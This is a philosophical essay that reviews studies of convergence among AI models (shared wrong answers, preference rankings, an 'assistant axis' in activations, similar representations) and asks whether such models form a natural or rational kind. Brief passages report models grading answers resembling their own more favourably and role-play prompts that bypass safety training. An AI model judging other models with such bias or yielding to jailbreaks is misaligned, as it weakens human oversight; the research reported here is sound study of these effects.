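*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 71 models, the rates were 60% and 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, in the larger set, between models with the same base architecture. After the researchers allowed for these factors, more accurate models still made more similar mistakes.

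Random choice is a lenient baseline because writers of multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers, and two people who had never met might fall for the same one. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, and two models that both answer those correctly would be counted as sharing a mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

Models from different companies may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

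Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

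Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. But the expected agreement is calculated as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong answers can inflate this measure too.

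These similarities help predict how models judge one another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each marker gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked.

Post-training explains part of the trend, since Goel and colleagues found it to be stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Shared data could explain much of the rest. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives a possible example from education, in which language models' ratings of lesson transcripts agreed more with one another than with those of trained human observers. The paper suggests that this may be because the models share a text-prediction objective and were trained on much of the same web text. When models reach the same wrong conclusion,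 the cause may therefore be similar reasoning or shared sources.

### Preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for shared preferences. They repeatedly asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. There were 500 possible outcomes, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of position. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model seemed to value it, by fitting

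P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the averages are equal.

The better models did on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the more alike their lists of utilities were. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that it happens because the models' training data overlap, but they did not test this explanation.

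Some of the trend could come from a drop in noise. If two models have identical preferences, but noise makes up half the variance in each one's measured utilities, the two sets of measurements will have a correlation of only 0.5. If the noise falls to a tenth of the variance, the correlation rises to 0.9, although neither model's preferences have changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models choose more consistently, so this effect should make them look more alike. The researchers could check this by estimating the noise from repeated measurements of each model.

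Other researchers question whether the choices reflect preferences at all. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, a model's preference for the improving outcome rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of cases. Larger models did not do consistently better. From smallest to largest, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%, and 58%, 74% and 59% when allowed to reason before answering.

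A single small dip in preference counts as a failure on this test, even though most models' choices moved in the right direction overall. But a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all passes, because its preference never falls. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, and its average preferences barely changed from one version to the next.

Incoherent models could still converge if they had the same inconsistencies. The models in this test were least consistent about personal freedom and religion and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, shared data would lead models to share inconsistencies as well as preferences.

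Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome the model had been offered preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal to try hard produced the preferred piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. A ranking that predicts a model's choices between two outcomes may therefore have little influence on its behaviour elsewhere.

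*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' broad rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across deployment settings, but that the rates at which they traded one outcome against another changed by large factors. If models have converged, they are more likely to share a rough order of preference than to agree on exactly how much they value each outcome.

The evidence that models agree is stronger when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers chose which of two questions to answer. They had similar preferences over questions and work tasks, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that involved uncomfortable truths. Post-training is an obvious possible explanation, since developers commonly train assistants to be cautious about sensitive topics.

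*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests the values that models infer from examples of people's choices, found that models from the same developer agreed only modestly more often than models from different developers, on about 77% of questions compared with about 72%. Most of the agreement therefore comes from something common to the industry, such as web text or similar methods of post-training, rather than from what each developer does differently in post-training.

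Researchers haven't settled which stage of training matters more. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which found that 105 models tend to give the same one-word answers, reviews conflicting studies. One traced the narrowing of a model's answers to training on human preferences. Another found convergence earlier, when models learn from example conversations, and argued that this stage amplifies a tendency already present.

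The shared preferences may also be temporary. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the most capable models cluster around a common profile of values, but that successive releases in the same family have different profiles.

### Character

A language model can write as a pirate, a therapist or a ghost, but by default it writes as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal structure behind these characters in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

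Researchers told each of three models to play 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the model's activations over its answers in each role, which gave one list of numbers per role, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to professionals such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the professional end.

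| Direction | Qwen and Llama | Gemma with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Main | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near zero |

The figures show how similarly the roles line up along each direction in different models. Agreement is very high for the main direction and falls quickly for later directions. Three models are too few to show whether agreement changes with a model's ability.

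The main direction also affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activations of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on another identity, though Qwen tended to invent a human past while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. Pushing towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to bypass safety training. This is better evidence of a projectable structure than a similarity score alone, because the same intervention had similar effects in different models.

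Post-training can explain the default's position on the axis, since all three developers trained their models to be helpful assistants, but it may not have created the axis itself. When Lu and colleagues fed the same answers to a version of Gemma without post-training, the main directions were almost identical to those in the post-trained version. But the post-trained Gemma had written those answers, so the match might only reflect differences in style between, for example, a pirate's answers and a consultant's. A second test gives stronger evidence. Pushing versions of Gemma and Llama without post-training along the axis made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants. The axis therefore seems to build on characters already present in human writing, which all three models were trained on.

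The assistant character varies even within one model. Lu and colleagues found that conversations about emotional problems or about the model's own nature moved all three models away from the assistant end of the axis. The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracted it from Qwen in 30 other languages and compared each version with the English one, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. Spanish scored 0.91 and Swahili only 0.38, although two separate extractions in Swahili matched each other at 0.89.

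### What a rational nature requires

Lee and George argue that human beings have a rational nature, which includes capacities for conceptual thought and free choice. They define conceptual thought as grasping a nature that many things share, such as what it is to be water, rather than perceiving a particular sample of it. They consider a choice free if the person could have chosen differently even if everything before the choice had been the same.

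A neighbour score can't show whether models with similar representations think conceptually, because it measures only which inputs each model places close together. If several models place all pictures of dogs close together, each may have grasped what dogs have in common, or may only be sorting things that look or behave alike. Lee and George accept that other animals can do this kind of sorting, but don't regard them as rational.

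Shared preferences are even further from free choice as they define it. Two systems could rank 500 outcomes identically without either being able to choose otherwise. A language model set to pick its most probable answer in principle gives the same response to the same input, and adding randomness makes the response vary without making it a choice. Many philosophers reject this account of freedom and would count a choice as free if it responds to reasons in the right way. On their view, the tests of coherence and incentives are relevant, and the results are mixed.

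The assistant character is a poor candidate for a model's rational nature because the model can drop it, whereas an actor remains a rational being even while playing a fool. If a language model has a rational nature, it would have to be whatever lets the model play the assistant, the pirate and the ghost, and comparing those characters doesn't identify it.

Lee and George also distinguish a capacity that someone can already use from a root capacity. They think infants have the root capacity to reason because infants develop towards reasoning by their own nature. In Usama and Chang's comparison, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones. If similarity marked out a rational kind, networks with random weights would therefore be among its clearest members, even though they can't reason. A defender of this kind could reply that infants can't reason either, and that an untrained network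 might have the root capacity to do so.

The comparison fails on Lee and George's terms because they hold that a human being directs its own growth from within, whereas a training program adjusts a network's weights from outside. The same untrained transformer could become a language model or an image classifier, depending on its data and objective. The contrast is less sharp because infants also need outside help, and can't learn a language without other people, but the choice of what to teach an infant can't turn it into a different kind of being.

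McMahan's objection to the kind-membership view applies here too. A group defined by similar representations could include weak models that can't reason. Reasoning would then be only typical of the group, and the weak models would gain nothing from belonging to it.

So none of the measured similarities is the sort the kind-membership view requires. They could accompany a rational nature, as similar brains do in humans, but they could equally accompany shared text and training in systems without one. Evidence of a common way of reasoning would be more relevant. To get it, researchers would have to identify the steps by which one model reaches a conclusion, alter one of them, and find that the corresponding change in other models affects their conclusions in the same way. Even then, Lee and George would ask whether the ability belongs to the system by nature or its developers added it.

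## Whether shared learned structure can make a natural kind

Models with similar representations could form a natural kind even if they aren't rational, since gold is a natural kind and can't reason. Philosophers disagree about what a natural kind requires, and the evidence about AI models fits some of their accounts much better than others.

A similarity score can't define a kind by itself on any of these accounts, because it describes a pair of models, and a kind is defined by properties that each member has. Two gold coins are alike because each is made of atoms with 79 protons. For AI models, the defining property would be a particular arrangement of inputs that every member has, such as one that places dogs close to wolves and both far from jellyfish. A high score is evidence that two models share an arrangement, but it doesn't show what the arrangement is.

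### Clusters with a mechanism behind them

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits kinds for which no list of properties fits every member. Most tigers have stripes and four legs, for example, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. In passages that Slater (2014) quotes in *Natural Kindness*, Boyd defines such a kind by a cluster of properties that often occur together and by the "homeostatic" mechanisms that cause this. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, shared selection pressures and constraints on how the organisms develop.

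Similar representations could belong to such a cluster. Separately trained image networks tend to have interchangeable early layers, group photographs into the same categories and misclassify some of the same adversarial images. Training is the obvious place to look for a mechanism, and theorists have proposed several, including the demands of performing many tasks and the noise in gradient descent.

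On Boyd's account, convergence alone is not enough for a natural kind, because a shared mechanism must explain it. Evidence that one mechanism operates across the whole group is missing. If language models agree because they learned from the same web pages, while materials models agree because atoms behave in only one way, putting them in a single kind would repeat the mistake of treating jadeite and nephrite as one mineral because both are called jade.

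The word "homeostatic" also suggests that the mechanism restores the cluster after a disturbance, as sweating lowers a high body temperature. Researchers could test this by resuming ordinary training on the network whose representations Braun and colleagues turned into a picture of two elephants. If the usual arrangement returned, it would be better evidence for a homeostatic mechanism than more similarity scores from fully trained models.

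Carl Craver, whose objection Slater discusses, asks when two mechanisms count as the same. A contrastive image model and a language model both learn by gradient descent but have different objectives. Classifying mechanisms by training method puts the two models in one kind, while classifying them by objective puts them in two. Boyd needs a principled way to choose between these classifications. If he says that mechanisms are the same when they belong to the same natural kind, he needs a further mechanism to hold that kind together, and the same question arises about that mechanism.

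### When stability is enough

Slater concludes that mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for a natural kind. To show they aren't sufficient, he imagines a thermostat that sometimes shorts out. It is a homeostatic mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee a steady temperature. As for necessity, two nearly identical species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't be what keeps them alike. They may have inherited the same traits, which nothing has since disturbed.

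For Slater, what matters is that the properties go together reliably, whatever the reason. He calls this cliquish stability, after groups of friends. If three of five inseparable friends are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. Let [φ] stand for having a good number of the properties in a cluster, and let [φ₁], [φ₂] and so on stand for having particular smaller selections of them. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for anything x and for many of the selections,

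p □→ ([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x and [φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x and …)

The arrow ⇒ means "makes probable", and p □→ means "this would still hold if p were the case". The condition must hold for a range of suppositions p, and combinations of them, that are consistent with the laws of nature and relevant to the field. Doctors, for example, need to know how a heart attack would have gone if the ambulance had come sooner, but not if humans had evolved differently.

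A cluster for language models might have five properties:

- It predicts ordinary text well.
- It agrees with other language models about which passages are alike.
- It chooses the same wrong answers as they do.
- It has similar preferences.
- Its main direction of variation between characters runs from the fantastical to the professional.

On Slater's account, these models form a kind if finding any three of the properties in a new model makes the other two likely, and if this would remain true under reasonable changes in how developers train models. Researchers have measured each property, but on different models and usually one or two at a time, so nobody has shown that all five occur together. Where researchers have checked a link, the results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that image models with similar representations were more likely to fail on the same adversarial examples. But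 Koepke and colleagues found that, among newer language models, those with better results on reasoning tests no longer aligned more closely with an image model.

Slater's account is still the easiest for AI models to satisfy, partly because it lets stability depend on the field. An engineer who wants to know which attacks will work on next year's image classifiers only has to consider models that companies are likely to build, and similar representations may be stable enough across those models. A theorist interested in every possible learner also has to consider systems like the Picbreeder network, whose internal organisation was very unlike that of conventionally trained networks. The same cluster could therefore be a natural kind for the engineer but not for the theorist.

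Slater accepts this consequence, but it makes his account a poor fit for the kind-membership view of personhood. Lee and George think a being has a rational nature regardless of who is studying it or why. Membership in a kind that exists relative to the purposes of security engineers could not give a being moral standing that is independent of anyone's purposes.

Another difficulty is that nobody can directly observe what would have happened if training had gone differently. People usually judge how far a cluster of properties will hold by asking why the properties go together. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small, specialised animals, but someone who knew only that it floats and stings like a jellyfish might expect it to have the rest of a jellyfish's anatomy. So even if the definition of a natural kind doesn't need to mention mechanisms, it may be hard to decide whether something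 is a natural kind without considering them.

### Which properties cause the others

Khalidi (2015), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, agrees that a kind doesn't always need a mechanism to keep its properties together. He requires instead that some of the properties cause the rest. For gold, the core properties are the atomic number, 79, and one of a few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough to last. These core properties cause the atom's size and the energy needed to remove its electrons. When many such atoms come together under suitable conditions, these properties produce the colour, density and melting point of the metal.

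Khalidi thinks correlation between properties is not enough to make a natural kind. A chemist may be able to reliably infer gold's colour from its melting point and density, or its melting point from its colour and other visible properties. But neither inference shows which property is responsible for the others, and learning that is part of what scientists want from a classification.

If similar models form a kind in Khalidi's sense, the natural candidate for the core property is the way they arrange inputs internally. This arrangement would have to cause other things the models share, such as their mistakes and weaknesses. Alternatively, the training task might cause both the arrangement and the mistakes. The arrangement would then predict the mistakes without causing them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, and forcing the needle down has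 no effect on the weather.

Telling these possibilities apart requires changing a representation and observing the effect. The few experiments that do this have had mixed results. Pushing three models along Lu and colleagues' assistant axis affected them all similarly, which is good evidence that a shared direction has shared effects. But models' answers changed little when Usama and Chang removed certain activations. Braun and colleagues' altered networks also kept the same answers despite very different internal arrangements, though they tolerated noise in their weights less well.

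The arrangement as a whole is therefore doubtful as a core property, though particular directions within it may qualify. If the core property is instead training on a certain task with a certain sort of data, models trained that way could still form a natural kind. Similar representations would then help us recognise the kind, as colour helps us recognise gold, but would not define it.

Khalidi doesn't require a natural kind to have a sharp boundary, so similarity between models can come in degrees and still mark one. He also doesn't require a kind's members to share a huge number of properties. John Stuart Mill thought the members of a real kind shared inexhaustibly many, while Charles Sanders Peirce asked for only one beyond the property that defined the kind. Khalidi sides with Peirce, but notes that familiar kinds usually have many more than one. He distinguishes how widely an inference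 holds from how many different inferences a kind supports. Present evidence about AI models is modest on both counts.

The causal requirement also matters for explanation. Lemeire's *The causal structure of natural kinds* argues that stable clusters can account for predictions about a kind but can't fully account for its use in explanations. Saying that a ring conducts electricity because it's gold is shorthand for an explanation involving electrons. But saying that a model mislabelled a panda because the model belongs to the group with similar representations doesn't explain the mistake until someone can say how the representation led to it.

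### Copying and shared history

Ruth Millikan gives history a much larger role. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999), she contrasts kinds such as the chemical elements, whose members are alike because of timeless laws, with historical kinds. Members of a historical kind are alike because they were copied from one another or from the same originals, or because they arose in response to the same ongoing historical environment. Dogs are alike because they inherit their genes from other dogs, and printed copies of a poem are alike because they derive from one text.

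On Millikan's account, models that descend from the same weights easily qualify as a kind, since they keep recognisable marks of their origin. Separately trained language models may also qualify, because they share surroundings such as web pages and training methods. Researchers testing for independent convergence treat this same overlap as contamination.

But a historical kind would exclude some models that independent convergence was meant to include. If engineers on another planet trained a network on their own civilisation's writing, and it arranged concepts as our language models do, it would still not belong to the same historical kind as our models.

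Such a network might still belong to a kind without a shared history. In *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences*, Millikan agrees with Boyd that some clusters have only "eternal grounds". Asteroids, for example, are alike because the same forces formed them from similar material in similar conditions, not because of copying or a hidden essence. If independently trained networks form a natural kind, it is probably of this type, with gradient descent as the force and data about the same world as the material. We still lack evidence that the similarity remains when the training data come from truly separate sources.

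Millikan also doubts that a single science can cover things that perform the same function in different ways. She thinks human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences, even if all four groups had beliefs and desires in some functional sense. Comparing representations bears on this argument because it can show how much the ways of performing a function differ. If robots and Martians turned out to organise information alike, a common psychology would have more to study than she expected.

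### What separately evolved eyes have in common

Biologists have long studied similarities that don't come from a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had, at most, a much simpler organ for detecting light. Fish and octopus eyes, for example, share some features but not others.

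| Feature | Fish | Octopus | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens that focuses an image | yes | yes | needed for a sharp image in this design |
| Lens denser at its centre | yes | yes | a uniform spherical lens would blur the image |
| Direction the light-sensitive cells face | away from the light | towards the light | how each eye develops |
| Blind spot | yes | no | nerve fibres leave through the retina in fish and behind it in octopuses |
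| The gene Pax6 helps to build the eye | yes | yes | inherited from the common ancestor |

A biologist who had studied only fish could correctly predict that an octopus's eye has a graded lens, because the laws of optics favour it, but would wrongly predict a blind spot, which results from how vertebrate eyes develop.

Paul Griffiths has argued that traits inherited from a common ancestor support richer inferences than traits that evolved separately. Descent passes on a trait's incidental details along with its useful ones, but selection makes unrelated traits alike only as far as their function requires. Bat and beetle wings both have to produce lift, but beetle wings have no bones, so we can't infer their structure from the arrangement of bones in a bat's wing.

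Adrian Currie argues that separately evolved traits are valuable as evidence. Several independent cases can support a general account of when a trait evolves, which biologists can then use to draw conclusions about a species they know little about. Inherited similarity is weaker evidence for such an account, because a trait shared by ten related species may have evolved only once.

Russell Powell's distinction between traits that evolve repeatedly from shared starting points and from different ones is especially useful for AI. When separate lineages evolve the same trait from shared developmental machinery, the repetition may be due more to that inheritance than to their environments. Repetition from different starting points is better evidence that the environment favours the trait. Camera eyes are a mixed case, because the lineages that have them share the gene Pax6 but evolved much of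 the eye's structure separately.

Two language models trained on the same archive of web pages resemble lineages with shared machinery, while an image model and a language model are more like lineages with separate starting points. Roughly as Griffiths would expect, related models share details that the task doesn't require, while unrelated models share only broad relations. On Currie's argument, researchers can still make useful predictions about these broad relations, provided they understand why the relations recur.

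The comparison with eyes also shows that parts can form a natural kind even if the wholes containing them do not. Camera eyes may well be a natural kind, since a biologist who knows that an organ is a camera eye can infer a good deal about its optics. But no one would group octopuses with fish as a kind of animal because both have camera eyes, and a biologist can infer little about an octopus from how a fish breathes or breeds. The interchangeable early layers of image networks might likewise form a kind of component without the networks forming a kind of system. The kind-membership view requires a kind of being, so a shared component would not be enough.

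### Grouping by function

Functional accounts group things by what they do, so clocks belong together whether they run on springs, falling weights or vibrating quartz. Daniel Weiskopf, in *The Functional Unity of Special Science Kinds* (2011), argues that psychology and neuroscience study genuine kinds of this sort. He uses examples from early vision to show that different physical mechanisms in different species can converge on the same functional properties.

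Similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a kind defined by function. The Clock and Pizza networks are both modular adders because they add numbers correctly, even though their intermediate calculations differ. Two networks can also encode the same information but use it differently, or one of them may not use it at all. *Representation with a capital 'R'* reserves the capital letter for representations that a system uses, and criticises RSA and similar methods for failing to establish that two systems use their representations in corresponding ways.

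A functional account still needs evidence that models use the structure they share. Stitching experiments come closer to providing it than similarity scores do, but the stitching layer can create a match that wasn't there. Better evidence would be a component, such as an edge detector, that does the same job in many models and whose removal damages all of them in the same way.

Functional kinds can also be too broad to support many predictions. An abacus and a phone both do sums, but someone who has studied the abacus can predict almost nothing about the phone except that its sums will be right. Weiskopf's examples from vision are more promising because the systems share functional properties at several levels, and so support more than one prediction. If AI models shared only the function of predicting text, the category would be about as informative as "things that do sums". Similar intermediate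 steps would make it more informative, so evidence about representations could support a functional kind without defining it.

### Similar in what respect

All the accounts so far assume that there is a fact about how similar two models are. Nelson Goodman denied this. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he gave the example of luggage at an airport, which an onlooker might compare by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner. Two bags can be very similar for the pilot and completely different for the passengers. The question of how similar they are overall has no answer, because any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others.

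Similarity measures disagree because each compares models in a different respect. The neighbour score can show a trend where CKA shows none, and on Goodman's view there is no point in asking which found the true similarity. Like "the bags are alike", "models are converging" is incomplete unless we specify in what respect.

Willard Van Orman Quine was more hopeful in his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*. He thought people find green things alike, rather than "grue" ones, because evolution shaped their sense of similarity, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Tracking some properties helped their ancestors survive, which is some reason to trust that sense but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

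No such history supports a researcher's choice of similarity measure, such as Huh and colleagues' switch from CKA to the neighbour score. We have reason to trust a measure when it predicts something that wasn't used to choose it. If the neighbour score predicted which attacks would carry over to a new model and CKA did not, researchers would have a reason to prefer the neighbour score for questions about attacks, though not for every question.

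Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on a general notion of similarity. Chemists can say which atoms two substances contain and how those atoms are bonded, so they no longer need to say that the substances are alike. Research on modular addition has reached this stage for a few small networks. A researcher can say that a network places numbers on a circle with a particular spacing and combines them by multiplication, and doesn't need a score for its similarity to another network. Nobody can yet describe large models this way, so researchers still rely on similarity scores. The case for a natural kind based on shared structure would be much stronger with such a description.

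### Whether the same geometry means the same thing

Paul Churchland held that a concept gets its content from its position relative to other concepts in a network's space of activations. Against this view, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore gave reasons to doubt that two networks would represent the same things just because they had identical arrangements, even if researchers had settled on a measure for comparing them.

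One of their objections was that we can't say two concepts occupy the same position in that space until we have said which dimension in one network corresponds to which in the other. Networks with different inputs or different numbers of neurons don't have matching dimensions. And if we match dimensions by what they represent, we assume the sameness of content that the theory was supposed to explain.

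Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell took up this challenge in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small networks to sort colour samples into categories. Different networks received the same samples in different numerical codes, and some had more hidden neurons than others. To compare two networks, they correlated the distances between samples in one network's representation with those in the other's, rather than matching dimensions. This is essentially the method that neuroscientists later called RSA. Networks trained on the same task arranged the samples similarly despite their different input codes and sizes. Churchland used an early version of the results in his reply.

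The experiment answers the objection about dimensions but is less useful on the question of content. All the networks learned to give the same colour names to the same samples, so the shared labels could account for much of the similarity. The researchers also knew which representations corresponded across networks only because they had presented the same samples to each network.

The distances between a network's representations do not alone determine what they represent. One network could learn to add hours on a twelve-hour clock and another to add months of the year. Both might space their twelve inputs evenly around a circle, and nothing about either circle would make it represent hours rather than months. The geometry wouldn't even determine which hour corresponds to which month, since the points on the two circles can be matched in 24 ways that preserve the distances.

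Richer arrangements are less ambiguous. The translators that Jha and colleagues, and later Dar, built for text-embedding models found matching passages without being told which ones corresponded. This supports Churchland better than Laakso and Cottrell's results could, because it shows that the shape of a space can sometimes determine how to match it with another. But matching two spaces doesn't connect either one with the world, just as two copies of a map with no place names fit together perfectly without showing which island they depict.

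Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, apply this debate to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They start from what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is in view but sometimes occurs when a horse is in view in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in bad light", and its response to the horse is not an error. A theory of content has to explain why the state means "dog" and is therefore wrong when a horse causes it. Landau and Keren argue that similarity measures can't explain this because they record only how representations vary with inputs.

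Each digit had its own colour in Smith and colleagues' pictures, which creates a version of this problem. Their shape network and colour network could both put all the green sevens in one cluster. Even a nearly perfect similarity score would not show that the cluster means "seven" in the first network and "green" in the second.

Landau and Keren go too far when they present the null calibration of Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. Their reason is that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. But calibration corrects only for chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if no similarity were due to chance, as it does for the green sevens.

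Their positive proposal, which builds on teleosemantic theories, is more useful. On these theories, which Millikan helped to develop, a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and its function comes from its history. That history is usually taken to be evolutionary, which would leave AI models without content, along with Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Nicholas Shea relaxes this requirement, holding that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Landau and Keren suggest that trained networks could acquire content in a similar way, and that researchers should study which later parts of a network use a representation and what they use it for.

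Shea had already applied a related idea to networks like Laakso and Cottrell's. In a 2007 paper, *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems*, he proposed that clusters in a hidden layer carry content because they help explain how a network classifies new samples correctly. This gives the right result for the green sevens. Only the digit's shape explains the first network's success in training, and only the colour explains the second's, so the two networks' clusters have different contents whatever their similarity score.

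Models could form a natural kind even if their representations had no content in common. Table salt and galena, an ore of lead, share no elements, but their atoms form the same cubic lattice, so both break into cubes. A kind defined by the geometry of its members' representations could support similar inferences, for example about how well its members tolerate noise. Shared geometry would not be enough for a rational kind, because reasoning has to be about something. If two systems had internal states with the same geometry, but one system's states represented hours and the other's represented nothing, the systems would not share a rational nature.

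### Kinds found by models and kinds of models

"AI models converge on natural kinds" can mean that the models have learned divisions that exist in the world, such as the one between metals and gases, or that the models themselves form a natural kind. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other. Mercury, alcohol and electronic thermometers give matching readings because they all track a real quantity. The match is excellent evidence about temperature, but taking apart a mercury thermometer reveals very little about the inside of an electronic one.

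Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, examined the claim about discovery. He proposed two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives examples of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the network's ability to use the concept. He concluded that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and others that people don't. Networks may also succeed by a shortcut, such as telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Two networks that both relied on snow would agree without having found the difference between the animals.

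The concepts that people lack are the harder case. A small change to a picture of a panda, invisible to a human, can make a network label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on pictures altered in this way classified ordinary photographs well. The networks had evidently learned patterns that people can't see but that help predict what is in a photograph. Buckner asks whether such patterns are real features of the world that only machines can detect, or artefacts of how the machines work.

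His example of an artefact is lens flare, the bright spots that appear when a camera points towards the sun. Lens flare is regular and even useful, since it shows roughly where the sun was, but it is a feature of the camera and not of the scene. If all neural networks produced something comparable, we would learn little about the world from their agreement, but a good deal about neural networks. Their agreement would then support the claim that the models form a natural kind, but undermine the claim that they have found one. Li and colleagues' later finding that similar models are fooled by the same altered pictures fits either possibility, because similar models might share a sensitivity to real patterns or an artefact.

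Conversely, several networks might all distinguish metals from gases correctly and have nothing else in common, as clocks that work in different ways can all keep good time. Culcu points out that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect different architectures to converge. But convergence doesn't establish that they have discovered real patterns, since shared data or training methods could produce convergence too.

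Seven of the materials models reproduced the trends of the periodic table, and chemists had independent evidence that those trends are real, so it is reasonable to say that the models found genuine kinds of atom. This does not establish that the seven models are themselves a kind, which depends on what else they share. A chemist could trust all of them about how sodium resembles potassium and still not know whether an eighth model, built in another way, would fail on the same unusual crystals.

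## Where the boundaries of such a group would fall

Suppose two models count as alike if they score at least 0.5 on some measure of similarity. Model A scores 0.6 with model B, and B scores 0.6 with model C, but A and C score only 0.3. No single group fits all three results. A group of all three models includes A and C, which aren't alike, and a group that leaves one out separates two models that are.

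If models A and B have similar enough representations to count as a match, and so do B and C, but A and C don't, then the group's boundaries depend on the membership rule. There are at least three possible rules, and the similarity scores give no reason to prefer any of them. If a model must match at least one existing member, all three models belong, but a long chain of such matches could link models with almost nothing in common. If every pair must match, there are two overlapping groups, A with B and B with C. If every model must match a chosen reference model, the group contains all three when the reference is B, but only A and B when it is A.

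The neighbour score allows cases like this. Suppose that six of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in B are also among its ten nearest in A, and that six are among its ten nearest in C. Six and six make twelve, so at least two of B's ten must appear in both A and C, but there need be no more. In general,

score(A, C) ≥ score(A, B) + score(B, C) − 1

If a model scores 0.95 with each of two others, those two must score at least 0.9 with each other, so the conflict is mild among very similar models. There is no such minimum when both scores are 0.16, which is about the highest that Huh and colleagues found between image and language models. CLIP, which lies between image and language models, could be a real example of B.

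With A, B and C, the clear cases conflict, which is a different problem from vagueness. Baldness is vague because nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but there are still clear cases of men who are bald and men who aren't. Khalidi and others accept natural kinds with vague boundaries of this sort.

### What would make a boundary

A gap in the similarity scores would make the boundary easier to draw. If every pair of models scored either above 0.9 or below 0.3, any cut-off between those values would produce the same groups. Tests for copied models come close to finding such a gap, because models derived from Llama 2 scored far higher for similarity to it than unrelated models did. But that gap separates derived models from unrelated ones, so it doesn't show where a group of independently trained models would end.

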